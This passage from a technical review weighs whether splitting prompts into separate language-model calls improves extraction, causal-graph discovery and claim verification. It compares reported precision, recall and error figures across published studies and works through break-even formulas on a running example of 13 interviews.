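Part of the benefit may come from chain-of-thought. In some joint answers, Llama wrote out a calculation, such as subtracting the total from the cash paid to get the change. These calculations can also give the wrong value. In one answer, Llama calculated the tax as 10% of the total. On another receipt, with a subtotal of 43.636 and a total of 48.000, that method would give 4.8 instead of the correct 4.364. Loem and Hosaka report accuracy but not precision, so their figures don't show how often each method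 supplies a value for a field that a document doesn't contain.

### Records that contain several fields

In *RegExtract* (Circi, Lionti and colleagues, 2026), models had to find every regulation on PFAS, a class of long-lasting synthetic chemicals, in 20 documents issued by US states. For each of the 46 regulations, the model had to fill in eight fields, such as the products covered, the exceptions and the date. It also had to fill in six fields about each document, including its title and legal status. Every value needed a supporting quote.

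They tried two splits with GPT-4o. One kept all the fields together but asked for the values first and the supporting quotes in a second step. The other asked about the document and the regulations in separate prompts. They also tried adding solved examples to the single prompt. Precision and recall in the table measure whether the model found the right regulations, and the value score measures how well it filled in the fields of those it found.

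| Prompting method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Value score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one step | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Values first, then quotes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Document and regulations in separate prompts | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| One step, with one solved example | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| One step, with examples for each field | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.74 |

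The model found more of the regulations with either split. Asking for the quotes later left precision at 1.00 but lowered the value score, while separating the document fields lowered precision and left the value score unchanged. The value score covers only regulations that the model found, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the model became worse at filling in fields. Finding additional, harder regulations can lower the average even if the model does just as well on the easy ones.

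These differences are also small for so few documents. Missing one of two regulations in a single document would lower average recall by about 3 points. Circi and colleagues also scored the methods on different sets, because they excluded documents for which a method produced unusable output. This left 19 documents for the single step, 18 for the two-step version and 16 for the separate prompts.

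The results are compatible with those from the receipts. Knowing a document's title and status is little help in identifying which products a regulation covers, so the model loses little when the two sets of questions go into separate prompts. A supporting quote depends on the value it supports, but the second step received the values from the first. Both splits kept the eight fields of each regulation together. If one call listed all the dates and another listed all the products, the developer would have no reliable way to tell which date belonged to which product.

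Circi and colleagues asked about each document field in a separate prompt. This improved extraction of legal status but had no clear advantage overall, and they concluded that most fields need more context. For example, models often missed the document's date, which usually appeared near the top without a label, and instead returned a later date that followed words such as "Approved on".

Splitting the prompt made less difference with a stronger model. In *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models*, May, Greß and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract 14 variables from each of 40 letters about cancer patients. Accuracy was 99.8% when they asked for one variable at a time and 99.5% when they asked for all 14 together, or about one error versus three among 560 values. Asking separately took 46.3 minutes, and asking together took 3.7. Other models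 wrote the letters from a table of known answers, so real medical records could be harder. May and colleagues report accuracy, but not precision, for this comparison.

Whether the answers constrain one another explains these results reasonably well, but only Loem and Hosaka tested this directly, and the studies also differ in their models, documents and scoring. This explanation suggests that using separate calls for health and schooling would do little harm with the 13 interviews. Using one call to extract all the causes and another to extract all the effects would be a mistake, because the researcher wants to know how the causes and effects are related.

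### Improving the prompt without splitting it

Solved examples can help more than either kind of split. In *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*, Gómez and Sánchez (2026) tested six prompting strategies on 2,400 synthetic Spanish invoices, including one that extracted each field in turn. The best strategy put three solved invoices in the prompt and asked for all the fields together. It reached an F1 of 97.6% with Gemini 1.5 Pro, more than 19 points above the prompt with no examples.

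Examples also made a large difference in the fusion papers, where the model had to produce a small graph for each passage. Sbodio and colleagues counted a graph as successful if it needed few corrections to match the experts' version, a measure that counts missing and invented items together as errors. Under their strict threshold, the best prompt without examples succeeded on 15.3% of passages and the best one with examples on 45.9%. A developer who splits a prompt that has no examples may therefore credit splitting with a gain that a few examples would have produced more cheaply.

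For open-ended lists, a developer can also use gleaning, in which the model receives the passage and its own first list, then adds whatever it missed. Edge and colleagues introduced gleaning in GraphRAG so that they could use larger chunks. They first make the model answer yes or no to whether it missed anything. If it answers yes, they prompt it again, stating that "MANY entities were missed in the last extraction". That wording encourages a longer list whether or not much is missing, and they measured the effect of gleaning by counting entity references.

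*post-graph-rag* (Rajah, 2026) measured gleaning on 40 chunks of Wikipedia text with Llama 3.3 70B. One extra call per chunk raised the number of relationships from 321 to 450 and the number of entities from 403 to 447. The version with gleaning also merged different names for the same entity, which removes duplicates, so the gain from gleaning may be somewhat larger. Rajah calls the increase a gain in recall, but there was no answer key, so nobody knows how many of the 129 additional relationships are true. An automatic filter rejected vague relationships such as "relates to" but couldn't check the rest against the text.

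Some of the gain may also come just from trying again. When Duran and colleagues ran the same extraction call three times on one page, it returned 1, 39 and 2 relationships. With that much variation, a second prompt that didn't mention the first list could also turn up many new items, but Rajah didn't test this.

Having a model review its answers seems to help less when the output is a fixed form, perhaps because omissions are obvious in a form. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, three models each filled in 14 background details for each of 36 medical studies. Prompts that asked a model to reflect on its own answers raised the share of error-free entries from 81.6% to 85.0% for ChatGPT-4o, and by less than two points for Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Chain-of-thought prompts changed the results by less than 1.5 points in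 either direction. These figures again measure accuracy, not precision.

Gleaning also takes fewer calls than fine splitting. Cutting a 2,400-token chunk into four requires four calls, while one round of GraphRAG's gleaning requires three, including the yes-or-no check. For the 13 interviews, the researcher could keep every report in the prompt, ask for a complete list and then ask once for what was missing. This would keep the nurse's and the driver's accounts together and take two calls instead of 13. It is harder to say whether it would find as many true relationships, because Edge and colleagues compared gleaning with smaller chunks only by the number of entity references each produced.

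## Relationships that cross the split, and what it costs to cover them

Whether each of the 13 interviews should get its own call depends largely on how many relationships cross from one report to another. Let w be the share of true relationships that sit inside a single part of the split. The remaining share, 1 − w, consists of cross-part links. Recall after splitting is then

recall = w × (recall within parts) + (1 − w) × (recall across parts)

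With one report per call, recall across parts is zero. In the running example, 16 of the 20 relationships are within single reports, so w is 0.8. Suppose the single prompt finds 60% of all relationships, while the separate calls find 85% of those within reports. Splitting then gives a recall of 0.8 × 85%, or 68%. If only 12 of the 20 relationships were within single reports, recall would be 51%. The two methods have equal recall when w is 0.60 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.71.

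This assumes that the single prompt finds both kinds of relationship equally well, which is probably too generous. Combining the nurse's account with the driver's takes more inference than finding a cause and effect in the same sentence. Suppose instead that the single prompt finds 65% of the relationships within reports and 40% of those across them, which still comes to 60% overall when w is 0.8. Splitting raises recall when

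w × (recall gained within parts) > (1 − w) × (recall lost across parts)

Here the gain is 20 points and the loss is 40, so the break-even value of w falls to 0.67.

w also depends on where the developer splits the prompt. Putting the driver and the nurse in the same call makes their link a within-part relationship, but larger parts tended to lower recall within parts in the chunk-size experiments. The formula also weights every relationship equally. A researcher who mainly wants the four links that can't be found in any single interview is better off with the single prompt, even though its overall recall is lower.

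### How many false entries cancel the gain

A rearranged formula for F1 makes the effect of false entries easier to see:

F1 = 2 × (true relationships found) ÷ (relationships reported + true relationships in the answer key)

The single prompt reported 12 true relationships and 3 false ones, for an F1 of 69%. The separate calls find an average of 13.6 true relationships, or 85% of 16. If they also report three false ones, F1 rises to 74%. With six false ones F1 is 69% again, and with ten it is 62%. Six false relationships from 13 calls is fewer than one for every two calls, so even a slight tendency to invent relationships in each report would cancel the eight-point gain in recall.

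### Putting each report in several calls

A developer can restore links between reports by using overlapping groups. The most direct way is to make one call for every pair. For 13 reports, this takes 13 × 12 ÷ 2 = 78 calls, and the model reads each report 12 times.

Groups of four need far fewer prompts. Each group contains six pairs, so 13 groups can cover all 78 pairs if no pair repeats. One way to do this is to number the reports from 1 to 13 and start with reports 1, 2, 4 and 10. Adding one to each number in a group gives the next group (2, 3, 5 and 11, and so on), with 13 followed by 1. For most other numbers of reports, some pairs have to repeat.

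| Design | Calls | Times the model reads each report | Pairs that share a call (of 78) | Triples that share a call (of 286) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 1 | 1 | 78 | 286 |
| One report per call | 13 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Every pair | 78 | 12 | 78 | 0 |
| Groups of four | 13 | 4 | 78 | 52 |

If the groups of four find half of the links between reports and still find 85% of those within them, the break-even value of w in the first example drops from 0.71 to 0.29. Recall within reports could rise or fall, because each call has more to list but the model reads each report four times. The repeated readings also give the model four chances to report something false.

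The 13 groups still don't cover most links that need three reports. Suppose a clinic manager says in a third interview that the clinic lost its funding because patients had missed so many appointments. Tracing the lost funding back to the bridge requires the interviews with the driver, the nurse and the manager in the same prompt. The 13 groups contain only 18% of the possible triples, and covering every triple with groups of four would take at least 72 calls.

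A program can sometimes rebuild such a chain by joining shorter links: bridge to bus, bus to appointments, and appointments to funding. It could even join the driver's link to the nurse's when each call included only one report. But the names have to match, and errors accumulate. If each of three links has an independent 80% chance of being right, the whole chain is right about half the time. Joining also fails when one report supplies only context, such as a date, because that report has no link to join.

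### Why a pair of variables is not enough

Researchers face a similar choice when they use language models to build causal graphs. In these graphs, each point is a variable, such as smoking, and an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. The model usually gets the variables' names and descriptions but no documents, so it relies on what it learned in training. The researchers compare its arrows with those in a graph drawn by experts. These experiments split up the questions rather than the text, but they show what happens when a model judges each relationship without considering the others.

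In *Causal Order*, Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues (2023) explain that asking about two variables at a time can add a false arrow to a causal graph for every indirect effect, even if the expert answers every question correctly. Suppose smoking causes lung damage, which causes respiratory disease. An expert asked only about smoking and respiratory disease would correctly say that smoking causes the disease. But if the graph also includes lung damage, a direct arrow from smoking to respiratory disease is an error. In a chain of five variables, a perfect expert would draw the four true arrows and six false ones, for a recall of 100% and a precision of 40%.

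Language models add many false arrows in practice. *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (Verma, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) tested pair prompts on Asia, a standard network about lung disease with eight variables and eight arrows. GPT-4o found all eight arrows but added about 11 false ones, for a precision of 42% and an F1 of 0.59. GPT-3.5 had a precision of 24%, or roughly 33 arrows among 28 possible pairs, so it must have drawn arrows in both directions for some pairs.

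### Asking about three variables

Vashishtha and colleagues address this by asking the model about every group of three variables and telling it to avoid cycles, in which a variable ends up causing itself. Each pair then appears once with every other variable, and the most common answer is used for the arrow between them. A stronger model settles ties. A program then breaks any remaining cycles by removing the arrows on which the answers disagreed most. For 20 variables, this takes 1,140 calls, compared with 190 for pairs. Vashishtha and colleagues estimate that a 100-variable graph would cost $55 with triples and $574 with pairs, but triples are cheaper only because GPT-3.5 handles most of them, while GPT-4 handles all the pairs.

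On Child, a 20-variable, 25-arrow network about heart disease in newborns, GPT-3.5 made 177 errors with pairs and 28 with triples. An error is an arrow that someone would have to add, delete or reverse to get the correct graph, so an empty graph would have had only 25. Most of the improvement came when the program removed arrows, which left half the variables with none. Before that, the triples had produced 138 errors, the same number as pair prompts with solved examples and chain-of-thought.

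Most of the reduction on this network therefore came from deleting arrows. Vashishtha and colleagues care more about whether causes come before effects than about the exact arrows, and by that measure the triples did well, because the resulting order contradicted only one true arrow. Triples also helped volunteers without training in causality. When they judged a version of Asia, pairs produced cycles and triples produced none, although the number of wrong arrows barely changed.

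Tests by Verma and colleagues cast doubt on whether a third variable reliably reduces false arrows. On the Asia network, triples lowered GPT-4o's precision from 42% to 30% and barely changed GPT-3.5's. On a five-variable network about a burglar alarm, triples raised GPT-3.5's precision from 57% to 66% but lowered GPT-4o's from 67% to 46%.

Groups of four may work better than triples. With GPT-3.5, they reduced errors from 14 to 6 on the Asia network, from 28 to 14 on a network about Alzheimer's disease, and from 30 to 19 on one about COVID-19. Vashishtha and colleagues still preferred triples, because groups of four hardly improved the order of the variables and doubled the number of calls for the two larger networks, from 165 to 330.

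### One variable at a time, or the whole graph at once

Another approach narrows the question but keeps every variable in the prompt. In *Efficient Causal Graph Discovery Using Large Language Models*, Jiralerspong, Chen and colleagues (2024) first ask the model which variables are not caused by any others in the list. Starting with those, they then ask which other variables each one causes, one variable at a time. Each prompt includes the causal links found so far, and a program rejects any new link that would create a cycle. This breadth-first search takes roughly one model call per variable.

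On the Asia network, GPT-4 found seven of the eight true arrows with both pairwise and breadth-first prompts, but the pairwise prompts also produced 13 false arrows, while the breadth-first prompts produced none. On the Child network, 10 of the 61 arrows from pairwise prompts were correct, compared with 12 of the 27 from breadth-first prompts. Jiralerspong and colleagues didn't try pairwise prompts on a network of 221 variables because they would have taken 24,310 calls. Breadth-first prompts found a quarter of that network's 770 arrows, and 58% of the arrows they produced were correct.

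The simplest alternative is to ask for the whole graph in one call. *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared all three approaches on nine networks. Its whole-graph prompt asks for the arrows in two formats, and a program requests a new answer if the two versions differ or the graph contains a cycle. The table shows the average number of errors over five runs. An empty graph would have as many errors as there are true arrows.

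| Network | Variables | True arrows | Errors, pairs | Errors, breadth-first | Errors, whole graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 5 | 4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Asia | 8 | 8 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Child | 20 | 25 | 19.6 | 20.4 | 21.6 |
| Insurance | 27 | 52 | 37.6 | 48.4 | 35.6 |
| Alarm | 37 | 46 | 60.0 | 36.2 | 41.8 |
| Hailfinder | 56 | 66 | 551.0 | 243.0 | 76.8 |
| Blockchain | 12 | 13 | 37.4 | 29.0 | 15.2 |
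| Covid | 15 | 34 | 82.6 | 74.6 | 45.0 |
| Disputed3 | 27 | 34 | 41.2 | 21.6 | 15.6 |

The pairs method did about as well as the other methods on some of the smaller networks, but on Hailfinder, a weather-forecasting network, it took 1,540 calls and made seven times as many errors as the whole-graph prompt. The last three networks are newer and less likely to have appeared in the models' training data, and the whole-graph prompt made the fewest errors on all of them. Those whole-graph results came from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Eight other models made between 54 and 82 errors on Hailfinder with the same prompt, so its advantage on that network doesn't depend on o3. But all three methods did worse than an empty graph on Hailfinder, Blockchain and Covid.

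Whole-graph prompts also become less accurate as networks grow. In *Scalability of Bayesian Network Structure Elicitation with Large Language Models*, Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2024) had several calls each propose a whole graph and kept the arrows that appeared in more than half of the graphs. Accuracy still fell substantially on larger networks. *CauTion* (2026) attributes this kind of decline to having to judge every pair in a single prompt. That explanation fits the earlier evidence about the number of items in a call, but judging pairs separately produced far worse errors on Hailfinder.

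Some of the benefit of whole-graph methods comes from making several attempts. In *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini propose three whole graphs, merge the two that a program scored highest, and revise the result. This took three requests, one of which returned three responses. On Child, the average F1 was 0.30, compared with 0.22 for pairs and 0.13 for breadth-first prompts. A single whole graph without merging also scored 0.22, so on that network asking for the whole graph at once was no more accurate than asking about pairs, although it took far fewer requests. Pairs and merging also failed in different ways, with pairs producing 134 arrows in one run and the merged graph containing 20.

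A sparse graph can omit a relationship that an analysis depends on. In the Alzheimer's network, sex affects scores on a cognitive test only through brain volume. Nagesh and colleagues used each graph to estimate whether sex affects the scores. The merged whole graphs had the fewest errors, but all five led to the wrong conclusion, usually because they had no arrow from sex to anything. The graphs from pairwise and breadth-first prompts had more errors, but included the correct path in some runs.

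### More evidence in the same call

Causal graphs test what a model already knows. A study of computer break-ins is more like the interviews, because the evidence is in separate pieces of text. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis*, Cadet, Koh and colleagues (2026) turned the logs from 17 malware incidents into chunks, each usually summarising one kind of event. For each question, a search program added the most similar chunks to the prompt.

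In one incident, the first chunk showed that a computer at one network address had triggered security alerts. A second showed which employee had logged in from that address, and a third showed that the same address had downloaded a malicious script. Identifying the employee whose account was involved required matching the address across chunks. The table shows average recall on 129 questions as the number of chunks in the prompt increased.

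| Model | 1 chunk | 3 chunks | 7 chunks | 14 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39% | 72% | 94% | 94% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 71% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | 68% | 81% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 62% | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 46% | 60% | 67% | 66% |

Splitting the logs would lose less accuracy than the rise from 39% to 94% suggests. When the prompt held one chunk, no call read the others, but a developer who split the logs would send every chunk to some call. Adding chunks also makes the prompt more likely to contain the answer, even when the question doesn't require combining chunks. Claude Sonnet 4 often answered "Not found" when it had only one chunk, which helps explain why it started below the OpenAI models.

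For 42 of the questions, the answer was a list whose items were spread over at least two chunks. With seven chunks, Claude Sonnet 4 found 89% of those items, and the four OpenAI models found 47% to 53%. Cadet and colleagues attribute the gap to the ability to combine sources, and the OpenAI models did often list items from only one source. Separate calls might also have found some of the items, since all the evidence for an item can be in one chunk. Still, under the break-even formula, a model that makes little use of a second source has less accuracy to lose from a split.

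Searching for relevant chunks also takes far fewer calls than reading everything. One incident had 3,694 log entries, and Claude Sonnet 4 could take only 158 per call. Cadet and colleagues calculate that asking eight questions about all the entries in batches would take 192 calls, compared with eight when a search chose the chunks. This reduction depends on the search finding every chunk needed for the answer.

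### Combining wide and narrow calls

A developer can also run one wide call on all 13 reports and a narrow call on each report, then merge the lists. This takes 14 calls, and the model reads each report twice. At the rates given earlier, the narrow calls find 85% of the relationships within reports, and the wide call finds 40% of the links between them. If 80% of all relationships lie within a single report (w = 0.8), the merged list has a recall of at least 76%, compared with 60% for the single prompt and 68% for the narrow calls alone. If the two passes miss relationships independently of each other, recall rises to 84%.

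The merged list also contains the false entries from both passes. If the wide call adds three and the narrow calls add six, with no overlap, F1 is between 69% and 73%, so the gain over the single prompt is small or nonexistent. The wide call would probably do better if it were limited to relationships that need more than one report, which would leave four items to find instead of 20.

Another option is to keep the narrow calls but give each one a shared list of all the entities in the collection, such as people and events. *iText2KG* (Lairgi, Moncla and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-4. The system first extracts the entities from each block of text and, like ATOM, matches them by similarity. It then prompts for the relationships in each block, supplying either that block's entities or those from every block.

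With the full list, the model also reported relationships that the text only implied, including some that involved entities the block never mentioned. Precision fell from 94% to 83% on computer science texts and from 90% to 81% on texts about music. Lairgi and colleagues describe the resulting graph as richer but don't report recall, so the size of the benefit is unclear. When a shared list is added to the call with the nurse's interview, the model can see that a bridge closed, but not that the closure stopped the bus. If the model then links the bridge to the missed appointments, that link is a guess, even though it is correct.

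The matching step is useful even without the longer list. On company websites, about 30% of the entities from two other extraction programs were unmerged duplicates, while iText2KG left none. Consistent names would make it easier for a program to join the driver's link to the nurse's.

A developer can also use the wider calls only for the parts most likely to be related. For causal graphs, *Causal Ensemble Agent* (2026) asks the model about only some of the pairs, using 237 calls across its test networks instead of 1,483. For the interviews, a program could pair only the reports that mention the same place or event. The nurse and the driver both mention the morning bus, so the program would pair their reports, but it would miss the link if one of them called the bus "the early service".

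## Independent sub-tasks in fact checking, arithmetic and grading

Splitting a prompt should be most likely to help when the parts are independent, because no links between them are lost. Some common tasks come close to this. A model that checks a summary against its source can compare each sentence with the source separately. Long multiplication consists of smaller multiplications, and a grader can judge an essay's vocabulary without judging its grammar.

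### Split, solve and merge

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024) set out a theory for tasks like these in *An Examination on the Effectiveness of Divide-and-Conquer Prompting in Large Language Models*. In their version of divide-and-conquer prompting, the model also divides the task and merges the results, in separate calls. It keeps dividing until every piece is below a chosen size.

To multiply 1,234 by 5,678, for example, the method cuts each number in half and computes four smaller products: 12 × 56, 12 × 78, 34 × 56 and 34 × 78. The merging call adds the right number of zeros to each and sums them:

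6,720,000 + 93,600 + 190,400 + 2,652 = 7,006,652

None of the four products depends on another. Two eight-digit numbers would take two rounds of halving and 16 products of two-digit numbers.

### Why a direct answer has a limit

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, pass text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A model that answers immediately therefore has the same number of processing steps for a long problem as for a short one.

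Computer scientists describe such limits with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length. Their gates can count how many inputs are on (for example, to check whether more than half are), and the number of gates may grow only moderately with the length of the input. NC1 circuits can add a constant number of layers each time the input doubles in length, but each gate takes at most two inputs. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1.

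The main theorem puts direct prompting at one end of a chain and divide-and-conquer at the other:

solvable by direct prompting ⊂ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ solvable by divide-and-conquer

The first link comes from earlier work on transformers. For the last link, Zhang and colleagues chose one of the hardest problems in NC1. The task is to decide whether one binary tree, the pattern, matches part of a larger one. Binary trees are branching diagrams, and here every node has one of two colours. Their procedure splits the pattern at its top node into a left and a right branch, then repeats until each piece is a single node. For a single node, it marks every node of the same colour in the larger tree. To merge two branches, it keeps the nodes in the larger tree that have the same colour as the node where the pattern was split and whose two children match the two branches, in either order. A transformer with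 a fixed number of layers can do each step, and the number of calls grows with the tree.

This proves that a suitable transformer exists, but not that any trained model would carry out the steps reliably. The proof also assumes slightly different transformers for the two methods. The limit on direct prompting assumes fixed numerical precision, while the tree procedure uses precision that grows with the length of the input. With growing precision, the known limit on direct prompting is TC0, so divide-and-conquer would be strictly more powerful only if NC1 is larger than TC0, which the proof doesn't establish.

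Chain-of-thought can solve anything that divide-and-conquer can, because the model can write the outputs of the splitting, solving and merging calls one after another in a single response. Divide-and-conquer therefore has a theoretical advantage only over a model that answers immediately. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps first, so the theorem is not a reason to split their prompts.

### How much text the model looks back on

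The case for splitting over chain-of-thought rests on a practical argument. To write each token, a model looks back on the input and on everything it has written so far. With an input of C tokens, the first token of the response looks back on C tokens, the second on C + 1, and so on. Over a response of n tokens, the average is

C + (n − 1) ÷ 2

Suppose a task needs ten answers of 100 tokens each. In one response, n is 1,000 and the average is C + 499.5. In ten separate calls, each call generates only one answer, so n is 100 and the average is C + 49.5.

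Zhang and colleagues' published formula for separate calls gives C + 49.005 instead, because for equal answers of r tokens it has (r − 1)² where their appendix derives r(r − 1). Averaging directly over the tokens gives the same result as the appendix, and the error makes no practical difference.

The size of C matters more. If each call includes a 3,000-token document, splitting reduces the average length from about 3,500 tokens to 3,050, or 13%. Much larger changes in length made little difference in the multi-item experiment by Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, so the shorter text alone probably doesn't explain much of any gain in accuracy. The removed tokens are the model's own earlier answers, so a more plausible benefit is that a mistake in one answer can no longer mislead the model when it writes the next.

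Zhang and colleagues conclude that splitting should help if a task is too hard to answer directly and contains many independent, error-prone sub-tasks. Long multiplication and fact checking meet both conditions. Addition does not, because it is easy enough to answer directly, and neither does planning, because each step depends on the one before.

### Tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

They tested these predictions on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. For arithmetic, they measured edit distance, the number of characters someone would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer. On multiplication, splitting gave the smallest edit distance of any method with both models. On addition, neither splitting nor chain-of-thought did significantly better than a direct answer.

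These results fit the theory, but edit distance doesn't show how often a method got the whole number right. The merging prompt also included an instruction to add the products carefully, step by step, so the best-scoring method itself used some chain-of-thought.

The fact-checking tests used two collections. HaluEval contains documents with summaries, some of which include errors that ChatGPT generated. SciFact pairs scientific claims with the abstracts of research papers, and GPT-4 expanded each claim into a short article. In both, the model had to decide whether a text contradicted its source. In the split version, the model checked each sentence in a separate call and then decided whether any contained a contradiction.

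In one example, the first sentence of a three-sentence summary contained the claim that investigators had recovered a video of the last moments of Germanwings Flight 9525. The source quoted a prosecutor who knew of no such video. When the model received the whole summary, it found no contradiction and even reported that the source confirmed the video. It caught the error when it received the first sentence alone.

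The table shows GPT-4's precision and recall at finding contradictory texts.

| Method | HaluEval precision | HaluEval recall | SciFact precision | SciFact recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 93.4% | 48.8% | 94.4% | 54.6% |
| Chain-of-thought | 90.1% | 58.7% | 94.2% | 61.0% |
| Least-to-most | 90.7% | 60.4% | 85.2% | 64.7% |
| Divide-and-conquer | 85.4% | 70.0% | 76.7% | 86.1% |

For every 100 contradictory summaries in HaluEval, splitting the prompt caught about 11 more than chain-of-thought and added five or six false alarms. On SciFact, it caught 25 more and added 22 false alarms. Splitting raised F1 on SciFact from 74% to 81%, but a moderator who removes articles automatically might well prefer chain-of-thought there.

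The merging rule increases false alarms because one flagged sentence is enough to flag the whole text. If the model wrongly flags each sound sentence 2% of the time, and independently, it will flag a sound ten-sentence text 18% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰). The same rule raises recall, so part of the gain may come from flagging more texts, not from judging sentences better. That can't be the whole explanation on HaluEval, where accuracy also rose, from 76.1% to 79.0% with GPT-4 and from 64.3% to 75.5% with GPT-3.5.

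The prompts also differed in wording. As printed in the paper, the sub-prompts require the model to analyse the statements one by one and choose a verdict for each, whereas the direct prompt requires it only to decide whether the summary contains any contradiction. A single prompt requiring a verdict on every sentence would have been a tougher comparison.

### Splitting claims into smaller claims

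Zhang and colleagues gave the model the right source and split the text only into sentences. Many fact-checking systems further divide a sentence into sub-claims, search for evidence on each, use a model called a verifier to score how well the evidence supports each sub-claim, and combine the scores.

One reason to split a claim is that a model may accept all of it when it has evidence for only part. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes this error as recurring with multi-part statements that the splitting step left intact. In *QuanTemp* (2024), a benchmark of numerical claims, splitting helped most when the evidence conflicted. The proposed explanation is that questions about the separate parts led to better search results.

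Other results are less favourable. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting claims into two to four facts each barely changed GPT-4's accuracy but multiplied the cost by two to four. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) investigated why such results disagree by combining three ways of splitting with three verifiers: AlignScore, the stronger MiniCheck model and GPT-4o-mini.

The table below shows some of their results for two splitting methods. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, while FActScore breaks a text into the smallest facts it can. The table reports balanced accuracy, the average of a system's accuracy on supported texts and on unsupported ones, so guessing scores 50%.

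| Texts | Verifier | Not split | VeriScore (sub-claims per text) | FActScore (sub-claims per text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% (2.6) | 56.9% (3.9) |
| Wikipedia claims | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% (2.6) | 71.1% (3.9) |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% (5.1) | 56.3% (8.7) |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% (5.1) | 57.9% (8.7) |
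| Bing Chat answers | GPT-4o-mini | 54.6% | 54.2% (23) | 49.6% (58) |

Hu and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade between easier questions and added noise:

accuracy without splitting = A(whole) × (1 − search error)

accuracy with splitting = A(part) × (1 − combined error)

A(whole) is the verifier's accuracy on the original text, and A(part) is its accuracy on the simpler sub-claims. The combined error covers bad splits and the search errors that accumulate over several sub-claims. Suppose the search error is 5% and the combined error is 15%. If a weak verifier judges 70% of whole texts and 85% of sub-claims correctly, splitting raises its overall accuracy from 67% to 72%. If a strong verifier judges 88% of whole texts and 92% of sub-claims correctly, splitting lowers its overall accuracy from 84% to 78%.

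Those numbers are invented, and Hu and colleagues didn't measure the errors in their formula. Their results follow the formula only loosely. GPT-4o-mini was the strongest verifier on the ChatGPT answers, yet it gained two points from one way of splitting and lost seven from another. The way a system splits the text seems to matter at least as much as the verifier's strength.

In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues made texts by joining one to nine single-sentence claims from Bing Chat answers, then varied the number of sub-claims GPT-4o had to split each text into. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine sub-claims. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six sub-claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. At every length, the best number of sub-claims was no greater than the number of sentences. *Optimizing Decomposition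 for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) also reports that verifiers don't always do best on the claims a standard splitter produces, and describes a small network trained to adjust the size of those claims.

### When true parts make a false whole

Splitting an answer into many sub-claims can also make a verifier reject more answers that are in fact supported. FActScore cut each Bing Chat answer into 58 sub-claims on average. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the system recognised only 17% of the supported answers, down from 84% without splitting. The system combined the sub-claim scores using a harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down sharply. If 56 sub-claims score 0.95 and one scores 0.01, the result is 0.36, below the threshold of 0.5.

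With MiniCheck as the verifier, the same split had the opposite effect, raising the share of supported answers that the system recognised from 23% to 87%. Balanced accuracy stayed close to 50% in both cases, so splitting mostly changed which verdict the system tended to give.

Hu and colleagues also examined errors in the splits. One claim said that France had cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistani citizens and deported 118 people because of Imran Khan's criticism of President Macron. The splitter produced one sub-claim about the visas and another about the deportations, but dropped the reason. The same could happen to the bus driver's statement that the company cancelled the morning bus because the bridge closed. Losing the reason is a serious failure for anyone checking causal claims, because a system could confirm that the bridge closed and that the company cancelled the bus, even if the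 real reason was a shortage of drivers.

In another case, the claim was that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal had founded the World Bank. The splitter turned this into the statement that they had not. The evidence would support that statement, so the system could mark the original claim as true.

Hu and colleagues recovered the lost accuracy by having GPT-4o review each split and either correct it or leave the text whole. FActScore's balanced accuracy rose from 58% to 67% on the ChatGPT answers, compared with 65% without splitting. On the Bing Chat answers, it rose from about 50% to 57%, compared with 55% without splitting. These gains suggest that careless splitting causes much of the lost accuracy, though some of the improvement may come from the additional call to a stronger model.

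### Evidence for each sub-claim

Splitting a claim may help little if every part comes with the same evidence. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested this on 399 claims posted on Twitter during breaking news. The claims had 1,169 sub-claims, and annotators marked which sentences in news articles were relevant to each one. The model Qwen3-14B then judged whether each whole claim was true or false. It received each claim's sub-claims together in one prompt, so the experiment varied the prompt's contents but did not split the verdict across several calls.

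| What the prompt contained besides the claim | F1 |
|---|---|
| All the evidence, no sub-claims | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims with correct verdicts, all the evidence repeated after each | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims with correct verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Sub-claims without verdicts, all the evidence repeated after each | 0.581 |
| Sub-claims without verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |

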